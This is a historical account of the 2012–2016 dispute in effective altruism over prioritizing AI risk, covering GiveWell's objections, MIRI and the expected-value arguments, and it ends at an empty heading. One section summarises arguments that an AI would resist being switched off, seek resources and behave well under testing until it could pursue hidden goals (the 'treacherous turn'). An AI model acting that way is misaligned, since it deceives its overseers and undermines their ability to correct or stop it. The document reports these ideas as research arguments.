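# Resistance within effective altruism to prioritizing AI risk, 2012–2016

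## The movement and the dispute

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members donate part of their income, or choose their careers, based on what they find. Between 2012 and 2016 they argued over whether preventing a catastrophe from future artificial intelligence deserved money and talent that could go to charities with proven results, most of which fought disease and poverty in poor countries. Those worried about AI feared that a machine far more capable than people would pursue goals its makers had not intended, and that nobody could stop it. Few people took this risk seriously in 2012, but by 2016 one of the movement's main funders had adopted it as a cause.

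### The people and organizations

The movement had no settled name when the dispute began. William MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates the term to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people setting up a charity in Oxford chose to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. Three months later Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, was still considering eight names, including "Optimal Philanthropy" and "Smart Aid", and leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". He listed GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours among the groups he considered part of the movement, but not the Singularity Institute, the charity that worked on AI risk.

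Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, started GiveWell in 2007. It investigates charities in depth, recommends a handful and publishes its reasoning. It was tiny compared with large foundations. Individuals gave $3.25 million to its top charities in 2011, according to a GiveWell board paper from July 2012.

The Oxford groups began among philosophers. Amia Srinivasan (2015) reports in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* that Toby Ord and MacAskill, as graduate students, each resolved to give away everything they earned above a fixed sum, £18,000 a year for Ord and £20,000 for MacAskill. In 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in an average working life, followed in 2011 with advice on choosing a career that does the most good. The Centre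 for Effective Altruism was the legal umbrella for both.

The Singularity Institute had different origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but he came to worry about the dangers, and by the time of the dispute the Institute aimed to ensure that the first very powerful AI would be "friendly", meaning that its goals would fit human values. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Much of its support came from readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky and others wrote about rationality. Karnofsky (2011) published notes from his interview with the Institute's staff that February. The staff said the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. Another donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn,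 had by their account spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and found none. By comparison, GiveWell was then running on about $200,000 a year and hoping to double that, according to a plan that a reader quoted in the LessWrong thread *Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)?* (2011).

These circles had known one another for years before they shared a label. Karnofsky's history of the period, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, begins in 2007, when he started GiveWell and met several people close to the Singularity Institute. He calls them "pre-effective-altruists" because altruism did not then seem to him to be their central interest. He found their ideas fascinating but thought their track record was thin. The argument over AI therefore took place while donors concerned with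 poverty and a group concerned with the far future were still becoming one community, which had not yet agreed on its priorities.

### Expected value, existential risk and the choice of a cause

Much of the dispute concerned the use of expected value, the average result of an action, calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a rescuer can either save 5 people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The certain rescue has an expected value of 5 lives and the gamble 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so the gamble has the higher expected value even though it saves nobody 99 times in 100.

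The choice depends on the 1% figure. At 0.5% the two options tie, and at 0.1% the gamble saves one life on average. Researchers can run trials to find out roughly how often a program such as handing out bed nets against malaria works, but they have to estimate the odds from argument for a machine that nobody has built. In this example, an estimate that is ten times too high reverses the choice.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the concept, which includes futures in which people survive but never recover what they have lost. Karnofsky acknowledges in his account for Open Philanthropy that he at first took the term to mean only extinction. Pandemics and asteroid strikes can be existential risks, and the Singularity Institute considered unfriendly AI the largest known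 one.

When a risk of this size goes into the formula, small changes in probability produce very large numbers. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked for Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a comment on GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010). He estimated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, or 1% of a world population of about 7 billion, even if one counted only people already alive. Most advocates of the cause also counted future generations, which makes the figure many times larger.

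In his replies in the same thread, Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities as such. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths (an expected value of one life) if he had high confidence in the numbers. But he had no such confidence about the projects people had described to him.

Since nobody can fill in every number, effective altruists came to compare causes by three rougher tests. Importance is how much is at stake. Neglectedness is how little others are already doing, which matters because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. Tractability is how far extra work would help. An enormous problem may still be a bad choice for a donor if governments already spend billions on it or if nobody has a workable idea of what to do.

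Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's work with the foundation Good Ventures, used these tests to choose its focus areas between 2013 and 2015. Karnofsky recalls in the same account that after AI risk had attracted public attention and a large gift from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, he worried that the events that had convinced him had convinced others too, and that the cause was no longer neglected by the time he saw its merits.

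In the early years he had accepted that AI risk met the first test but not that it met the third. In the 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he agreed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that so many people laughed off the discussion, but he declined to call the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

### GiveWell's standard, and why donors kept asking

GiveWell's early standard explains a good deal of this reluctance. From 2007 it looked for programs that were proven, scalable and cost-effective, meaning that they changed many lives per dollar. GiveWell's reference page *Our Criteria* (2012) lists the requirements as strong evidence of impact, high cost-effectiveness, room for more funding, and enough openness for an outsider to check the other three. According to the page, GiveWell placed only limited weight on its own cost-effectiveness estimates because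 they were so approximate, and used them mainly to spot extremely large differences between charities.

GiveWell's focus on global health came from its search for evidence, not from a rule, according to Karnofsky (2012) in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*. In its first year, GiveWell invited many kinds of charities to apply and asked each to make its case. Few had convincing evidence of their own, but certain programs, such as distributing insecticide-treated bed nets, had strong published research behind them regardless of which charity ran them. GiveWell therefore reviewed the research itself, drew up a list of priority programs and looked for charities that delivered them. In 2011 it also considered groups outside the list that seemed to have unusual upside, but found none promising enough to recommend. The programs that passed its review were concentrated in health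 and nutrition, which Karnofsky attributed to those fields being unusually easy to measure.

A charity that tries to prevent a catastrophe decades away can hardly pass a test of this kind. On LessWrong, one defender of the Singularity Institute compared it to the Manhattan Project, whose value nobody could have measured in "cities destroyed per year" while the work was under way. The point is reasonable, but a donor who accepts it loses the main safeguard GiveWell was offering, the chance to find out that a charity does not work.

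Donors asked anyway, partly because many of them belonged to both audiences. GiveWell appealed to people who liked explicit reasoning about how to do the most good, and many such people read LessWrong. In 2010 LessWrong published an article in favour of giving generously and effectively, and held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. A 2011 thread was titled *Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)?*, which suggests how the site's readers framed the choice. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The person who started the thread wanted to support the Institute but was not yet convinced that it offered the best value per life, and planned to give to GiveWell in the meantime.

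Both sides also valued GiveWell's approval. Jonah Sinick (2010) argued in *Transparency and Accountability*, a LessWrong post, that the Institute was not open enough about its work to deserve donations. In the comments, he promised it $2,000 if, within a year, GiveWell gave it two stars as a choice for donors interested in existential risk. A representative replied that the Institute very much wanted GiveWell's approval and that two of its leaders were already writing to Karnofsky about it. The representative conceded that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively, and that the Institute did not either, at least not directly.

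When Karnofsky interviewed the staff a few months later, he asked whether more money would let them do more. They said they had no immediate plans for it, though a project to build friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Under GiveWell's criteria, that answer alone ruled out recommending the Institute to new donors. He still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors that the Institute was, in stock analysts' terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

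Until September 2011, GiveWell could also reply that the question lay outside its scope. That month it announced GiveWell Labs (later Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving), a project open to giving opportunities of any form and in any field. Karnofsky (2012) gives this as background to his critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Institute, and it could no longer decline on grounds of scope. Since GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute, he felt he owed them his reasons.

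### The course of the dispute

In August 2011, Karnofsky published an essay against taking expected-value estimates literally, written partly with the Institute's supporters in mind. On May 11, 2012, he published a critique of the Institute itself on LessWrong. In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the danger from AI at length, and public figures and at least one leading AI researcher responded well to it. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new organization concerned with such risks, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. That summer, effective altruists met at Google's headquarters in California for EA Global, where existential risk took up so much of the discussion that the press published critical articles. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, and that September Karnofsky publicly explained how he had changed his mind.

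Most of the resistance came from people inside the movement or friendly to it. Sinick, for example, accepted nearly every premise of the people he was criticizing. He believed that reducing existential risk was ultimately more important than aid to the developing world, and said he would very much like a credible charity to give to. He advised setting the money aside until one existed. Karnofsky was nearly as close to the views he criticized. He advised against funding the Institute, but in the same critique he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and said he planned to investigate it further.

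In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, Paul Crowley asked whether any charity that helps people alive today could match even a small reduction in existential risk, if one cares about total welfare. Robert Daoust preferred to relieve suffering that was certain and present, since risks are only risks. Karnofsky placed himself somewhere between the two. Not every critic in the press was hostile to the movement. Srinivasan's review of MacAskill's book severely criticized its philosophy and mocked the turn towards a "robot apocalypse", but when she was halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda.

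Some of the doubters later revised their views. In 2014, Sinick added a note to his post saying that the Institute had changed a great deal and that his criticisms no longer applied to it. Karnofsky went much further, reporting in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had gone from sceptic to advocate, both of work on AI risk and of effective altruist organizations, and that this change was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund them. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and he still had a good deal of sympathy for people who held his earlier views.

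## The case for putting AI risk first

Much of the case that Karnofsky came to accept in 2016 had been in print for years. Its advocates argued that future people matter and that there could be an enormous number of them; that machines far more capable than people are possible, perhaps within the century; that such machines would not share human aims unless someone worked out how to give them those aims; and that almost nobody was working on that problem. MIRI's short profile of itself, written for a book on effective altruism, opened with the first of these claims (MIRI, 2014).

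### What the future is worth

The argument from future people goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), a short paper on what humanity loses by being slow to settle space. Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10 trillion (10^13). If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^38 lives for every century of delay.

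Bostrom argued that ensuring humanity eventually settles space matters far more than speeding up settlement, because galaxies last for billions of years and nothing people do now could bring settlement forward by more than years or decades. On his figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion. He thought utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first priority, and that many other people should too. The conclusion follows on any view that does not discount a person's welfare because many others are also happy or because that person lives later.

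The fullest defence of the idea came ten years later, in Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead divided the future into periods of a century or so, asked how well each would go, and added up the results. This method assumes that a good period always adds value, that the amount it adds does not depend on what happens in other periods or on when it comes, and that a gamble is worth its expected value.

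Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, roughly until the last stars burn out. Multiplying these gives an expected future of 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. He compared this with a hypothetical humanitarian victory that made the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That victory is worth one extra century, so the small cut in risk is 100 times better.

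Each assumption has its critics. Economists often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Beckstead answered with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury 10 years from now matters over a hundred times more than the same injury 110 years from now, which is hard to believe.

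A more serious objection is that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Philosophers call such views person-affecting, and on the strict version, creating happy people is not good in itself. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead said that this view would defeat his argument, as would the view that the value of history has a ceiling, so that extra good periods eventually add almost nothing. He found both less plausible than his own view. On the strict person-affecting view, human extinction hardly matters except for its effect on people already alive. If value has a ceiling, discovering that a great civilization once flourished in an unreachable part of the universe would weaken the case for defending the Earth against asteroids.

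A more popular version appeared the same year, written by Beckstead, Wage and Peter Singer, whose arguments for giving to the poor had inspired much of the movement. They pointed out that conceiving a child who is sure to have a short and painful life seems bad for the child. If existence can harm people but never benefit them, they argued, having children is always wrong, because every birth carries some risk of misery with nothing to weigh against it. The argument is good but not conclusive, since a defender of the person-affecting view can reply that the parents' happiness should be weighed against the risk. One reader raised the underlying objection in a comment, writing that future generations "don't exist yet and therefore have nothing to lose."

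Beckstead did not claim great confidence in his thesis, and it did not imply that AI, or even existential risk, should come before everything else. Lasting improvements in values or institutions could also matter for billions of years, as could the side effects of ordinary good works. He roughly calculated that speeding up development by one year might add 100 expected years to civilization by shortening the period in which a nuclear war could end it, but he allowed that someone else's rough calculation might show a loss of 100 years instead. Someone could therefore fully accept his thesis and still fund bed nets.

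### Bostrom's arithmetic

The numbers people usually quote come from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He estimated that the future could contain 10^52 lives of 100 years each if our descendants learned to travel between stars and run human minds on computers. Even if this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives," or 10^20 lives.

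His inputs in fact give a larger number. A billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20, so the sum is

10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 expected lives,

which is ten billion times the figure in his sentence. Readers on a forum for effective altruists reached the same result in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. The slip does not affect Bostrom's conclusion, since 10^20 lives already outweigh anything a charity could do for people alive today. But when an answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without anyone needing to change their mind, the exact numbers are not doing much work.

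The same paper has a more cautious version of the calculation that leaves out space settlement and minds on computers. It multiplies 10^16 future lives by a cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. The result is 100 million lives, and this time Bostrom's own figure is correct.

Both versions assume that if humanity escapes disaster now, it will have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad later argued in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated, partly because they neglect how risk accumulates over time. If every century carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity could expect to survive only about nine more centuries. Saving it from one danger would then add a few centuries to its expected future rather than billions of years. Beckstead had already written that a long future is possible only if the risk per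 century eventually becomes extremely small. Someone who doubts it ever will can value future people as highly as Bostrom does and still reject his estimates.

Critics came to call such calculations Pascalian because a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines the result. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander replied that the AI risk movement did not depend on that argument or use it very often.

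### From the far future to AI

MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), written by its director Luke Muehlhauser, connected Beckstead's thesis to the institute's own work. Muehlhauser thought that machine superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task, was probably inevitable unless a catastrophe halted scientific progress first. He argued that once it existed, its goals would determine almost everything that followed. He compared this to launching a probe to settle distant solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach, where people on Earth can affect those systems only by affecting what goes into the probe.

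Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the most thorough argument for expecting machines to surpass human intelligence. Bostrom argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should eventually be able to produce it too. A machine would also have physical advantages over a brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and a computer can be as large as a warehouse. Bostrom reported surveys of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, though he did not put much weight on the date.

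He was more interested in what would happen next. In his account, the speed at which a system improves equals the effort and skill put into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system can do most of the work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Unless the difficulty rises just as fast, the system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or even days. The first project to get there might then be too far ahead for anyone to stop.

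The worry depended on the claim that very intelligent machines would not necessarily be kind, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years on LessWrong. He wrote that human values have many parts, and that a machine lacking just one of them could ruin the future. For example, a machine with every human value except the desire for novelty might find the single best experience and replay it forever. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that quite different goals lead to similar behaviour. Even a robot built only to play chess has reason to acquire more computing power and to stop people from switching it off, because it wins no games when it is off.

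Bostrom developed these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and gaining resources. An AI that runs a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible would, if it became powerful enough, turn the Earth into paperclips, even if it had no ill will towards people. Adding a kinder instruction might not help, because a machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

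Testing might not reveal the problem either. An AI that had bad goals and understood its position would behave well while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or alter it. It would act on its real goals only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a car or a drug.

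The step from these theses to disaster "by default" is less secure than the theses themselves. Orthogonality implies only that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, not that engineers would build one. Bostrom argued that a crude goal such as counting paperclips is much easier to write into a machine than human happiness or justice, so programmers in a hurry would tend to choose a crude one. This was a reasonable guess in 2014, though it concerned systems that nobody knew how to build. MIRI responded to the same difficulty by looking for ways a machine could learn what people value. According to the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the Institute called a solution to this "value learning" problem vital and believed that theoretical work could begin at once.

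### Who was working on it

The fourth claim was the easiest to check. According to Karnofsky's interview notes, in early 2011 about $80,000 of the Singularity Institute's $500,000 a year went to Yudkowsky, and several of its researchers received $1,500 a month plus room and board. Other risks of this kind received no more effort relative to the stakes. Beckstead, Singer and Wage knew of no systematic study comparing ways to reduce the risk of human extinction. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker from the Institute said it had turned towards technical research partly because it needed to make progress "since no one else will."

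Muehlhauser feared that governments and other powerful people would ignore the problem until the machines were only a few decades away, which might leave too little time to do the mathematics. A small group that started early could therefore matter a great deal, provided its work was useful. Beckstead had suggested to him a way to lay out the argument in numbered steps, and Muehlhauser thought the most dubious step was the claim that research on friendly AI is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out well. He named several alternatives, including better technological forecasting, better science in general, and the growth of effective altruism itself.

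### The case without future generations

Only the first of the four claims depends on the view that future generations matter. The other three concern whether powerful machines are coming, whether they would share human aims and whether anyone is working on the problem. A donor who cares only about present people loses the reason to think that existential risk outweighs every other cause, but still has a reason to compare it with them, because a machine that ended humanity would kill everyone then alive.

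In 2003, Bostrom considered how much reducing extinction risk would matter on a person-affecting view. He wrote that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people alive. He put that loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important without dominating everything else, and the best choice would depend on detailed calculation. He added that if people then living had even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy what advanced technology might offer, including much longer lives, they would have more to lose from a catastrophe. But they would also have a reason to want the technology soon, before they died of old age, and might accept some extra danger to get it.

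The kind of calculation Bostrom had in mind doesn't require tiny probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that $1 billion of research would remove one hundredth of that risk. Counting only the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2013, the research would save 3.5 million lives in expectation (7 billion × 0.05 × 0.01), at about $290 each.

The obvious comparison is with malaria nets. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2012) estimates that nets save a life for just under $2,300. The November 2013 update of GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012) puts the cost at about $3,400 per child's life saved and warns against taking such figures literally. By the later estimate, the hypothetical research is about twelve times as cost-effective as nets.

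That comparison somewhat understates the value of the nets. They mostly save small children, who may have 60 years ahead of them, while Bostrom's average victim of extinction loses 40. Counting years of life instead of lives reduces the advantage from twelve times to about eight. GiveWell's figure also leaves out nonfatal malaria and deaths among older children and adults.

These corrections have a small effect compared with changing the assumed benefit of the research. The table holds the risk at 5% and the budget at $1 billion, and varies only the share of the risk that the money removes.

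| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Compared with nets at $3,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 million | about $290 | 12 times cheaper |
| 0.1% | 350,000 | about $2,900 | slightly cheaper |
| 0.01% | 35,000 | about $29,000 | 8 times more expensive |

The two options break even when the research removes about 0.08% of the risk. Every input affects the result in proportion, so a tenfold error in the 5% would distort it as much as a tenfold error in the share removed. But a person who takes the danger seriously will probably put it between 1% and 50%, and at 1% the research in the top row still costs only about $1,400 per life. Nobody in 2013 had comparable grounds for choosing between the rows of the table. The true share could have been zero, if the research proved irrelevant to the machines people eventually built. It could even have been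 negative. The Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that publishing what they learned about building general AI might be dangerous, because it could help someone else build an unfriendly one first.

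## GiveWell's argument against taking expected-value estimates literally

Comparing AI research with malaria nets requires multiplying a very large benefit by a guessed probability. In *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, published on GiveWell's blog and LessWrong on 18 August 2011, Karnofsky argued that donors should discount rough estimates heavily even when the people making them have no bias, and that the most impressive claims often deserve the largest discount. He rejected the common defence that donors may as well use an honest guess because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

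### The approach Karnofsky opposed

He criticized what he called the explicit expected-value approach, which ranks charities by calculated expected value without adjusting for how uncertain the estimate is. People who reason this way often admit that their figure is rough, cut it by about 75% to allow for waste and failure, and find that the result is still higher than for any alternative.

One of Karnofsky's examples came from MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, who in 2010 had defended the charity Deworm the World. A standard reference work put the cost of treating parasitic worms at $3.40 per year of healthy life gained, and the charity spent about 74% of its money on treatment programs. MacAskill assumed that it wasted the rest, raised the cost to $4.60, and concluded that donors could recommend the charity without finding out what the other 26% achieved. Six weeks after Karnofsky's essay,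 GiveWell reported errors in the reference work's figure. Correcting them raised the cost from $3.40 to about $326, nearly a hundred times as much, so MacAskill's allowance for waste had barely protected donors against the real uncertainty.

Karnofsky also had in mind people who told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

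Karnofsky gave several informal objections before turning to the mathematics. In one, a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that giving the same $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. An explicit expected-value calculation seems to favour the research. One LessWrong reader replied that if the guess has less than an even chance of being right, the research saves less than one life on average, so the man should still save the child. That is correct, but it requires the man to turn his doubts about the guess into a probability, and Karnofsky complained that people rarely did this properly.

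He also thought such donors would investigate too little, since any money spent checking the program that looks best would not go to the program itself. Another reader objected that a check can be well worth its cost if it might redirect the money. Whether it is depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a donor has $1 million for a program with an even chance of being worthless, and can find out whether it is for $100,000. The check is worthwhile only if the next-best program is worth at least 22% of the first program's expected value. If a calculation puts one cause thousands of times ahead of the rest, a donor who believes the calculation will never pay to test it.

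Charities would also have an incentive to announce that they worked on whichever program had the highest estimate and disclose nothing about how well they ran it. Beckstead replied that if every donor were rational, a charity's refusal to share information would count strongly against it, but he granted that real donors are far from rational.

GiveWell illustrated its last objection with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second, but a ranking by average alone would put the first on top.

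Karnofsky had more confidence in these intuitions than in the model that followed. He wrote that even if the model turned out to be flawed, he would probably still oppose the approach until somebody answered the informal objections.

### Combining a prior with an estimate

BeerAdvocate, a site where drinkers rate beers, solved the restaurant problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. With the same numbers, the restaurant with three perfect reviews scores 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews scores 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what one believes about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it.

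Charities have no count of reviews, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, a physicist who a decade later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a more general version. Amodei assumed that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how wide such a curve is, with about two thirds of cases falling within one standard deviation of the middle, and the variance is its square. The best adjusted figure is then the average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

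adjusted mean = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error.

In Karnofsky's illustrations the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 is an average use of the money and 1 is a use better than about 84% of the others. Someone then estimates a donation's value at 10. If the estimate's error is 1, the adjusted value is (10/1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5. If the error is 10, the adjusted value is (10/100) ÷ (1 + 1/100), or about 0.1. The lower reliability alone reduces the donation's adjusted value from excellent to barely above average.

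| Error in an estimate of 10 | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

Choosing the prior is the hard part, because a donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody has good figures for any of these groups. In the comments on the version that GiveWell (2011) published, David Barry showed how much the choice matters. Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease, supposed that it described a charity in the top 5%, and calculated the cost per life saved for a typical charity in the field. The result was $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differed by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differed by a factor of ten.

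Karnofsky declined to write down a prior for charity. He thought his intuition drew on far more information than he could put into a formula, though he conceded that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Amodei agreed that the formula was useful mainly for showing that explicit estimates mislead, and doubted that anyone could estimate its inputs accurately enough to calculate with it.

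### Why a bigger claim can count for less

The most surprising result comes from making the error as large as the claim. Suppose somebody says that an action is worth X, but the figure is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The error then has a standard deviation of X, and with the same prior as before the formula gives

(X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, the highest any claim can reach. A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Doubling a large claim also doubles its error, so its weight falls to about a quarter and its adjusted value roughly halves.

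The ranges explain why. A claim of 1, with a likely range of 0 to 2, is some reason to think the action is better than average. A claim of 1,000 has a likely range of 0 to 2,000, which is so wide that the claim hardly helps to distinguish a true value of 0 from a true value of 2, so the prior determines the conclusion.

This is very different from a flat discount. Even if a donor assumes a 99.99% chance that a claim is worthless, a claimed value of one million still comes out at 100, and larger claims come out higher. Karnofsky's formula reduces the same claim of one million to about one millionth. He offered the formula as a way out of Pascal's mugging, the thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision.

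### What the result depends on

Karnofsky restated the model that November in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, and readers there tested its assumptions. Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the claim, and suggested setting it to half of X or the square root of X. Using half of X makes little difference, since the adjusted value still rises to a peak, now 1 instead of 0.5, and then falls. With the square root, the adjusted value becomes X/(X + 1), which rises towards 1 and never falls. If the error stays fixed at 1, the adjusted value is always half the claim.

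Karnofsky replied that he wanted to hold constant the chance that the action is no better than average. When the standard error equals the estimate, that chance is always 16%. Setting them equal is reasonable for a back-of-the-envelope figure that might be complete nonsense, but much less reasonable for an estimate that is large because good evidence shows the problem is large.

The choice of a bell curve also affects the result. One charity can do ten or a hundred times as much good as another, so a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the benefit, fits better. Karnofsky wrote that his analysis carried over to that case, and the formula does, but bigger claims no longer have to count for less. Suppose the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of one factor of ten. A claim that a charity does a million times as much good as a typical one then shrinks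 to a median of a thousand times, and a billion-fold claim shrinks to about 32,000 times, which is still the higher estimate.

The reversal returns only if the error also grows on the logarithmic scale. A million-fold claim would need a likely range from one to a trillion, and its adjusted median would then be only about 1.5 times a typical charity. An estimate for malaria nets is not that uncertain, though a guess about the effect of research on machines that nobody has built might be.

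A second complication is that the median of a log-normal distribution lies below its average, because a few very high values pull the average up. On the GiveWell blog, a reader named Guy Srinivasan noticed that Amodei's paper had confused the two. Srinivasan recalculated and found that very uncertain estimates still rarely produced large adjusted values. But the choice between median and average can change which charity ranks higher, as the table illustrates with the same log-normal prior and two invented charities.

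| Charity | Claim, compared with a typical charity | Error, in factors of ten | Adjusted median | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 100 times | 0.3 | 68 times | 85 times |
| Speculative | 1,000,000 times | 2 | 16 times | 132 times |

The speculative charity has the better average, although the well-tested one has the better median. Karnofsky described himself as neutral about risk in his giving, and a risk-neutral donor should go by the average. On these numbers, such a donor would still fund the speculative charity after discounting its claim by a factor of several thousand.

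Carl Shulman, a researcher who took existential risk seriously, objected that a normal prior has thin tails, which leave almost no room for extreme cases. It puts the chance of a charity lying more than seven standard deviations above the mean at one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held this prior could never believe that one charity was 100 times as good as another near the top of the field, because a hoax would always be a more likely explanation. Shulman pointed out that smallpox vaccination and the crop research of the Green Revolution seem to have been that good.

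Shulman also derived what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument" from the model. If humanity has a long and populous future, then the few million dollars a year spent tracking dangerous asteroids was an astonishingly good use of money. The prior almost rules out any use of money that good, so an intuition about charities would absurdly imply that humanity almost certainly has no such future.

Karnofsky accepted that nobody should hold a normal prior over lives saved, but he found a log-normal one defensible. He suspected, but said he had not proved, that his conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior in which the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He and Shulman returned to the subject on LessWrong in March 2012 and still disagreed about the right prior. Shulman's argument about thin tails was stronger, because a prior that cannot accommodate the eradication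 of smallpox is wrong. But a fat-tailed prior only allows good evidence to establish an extreme claim, and a rough guess is still not good evidence.

Other readers objected that the model does not suit all-or-nothing projects. A program to deflect asteroids will either save the world or do nothing, but a bell curve implies that it is almost as likely to kill billions as to save them. Karnofsky answered that his distributions described errors in estimating a project's expected value, which can be small even when the outcome is all or nothing. *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a sympathetic response on a philosophy blog, drew the same distinction between a well-established chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth and a subjective guess that some future technology will destroy it.

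### Whether the argument reached its opponents

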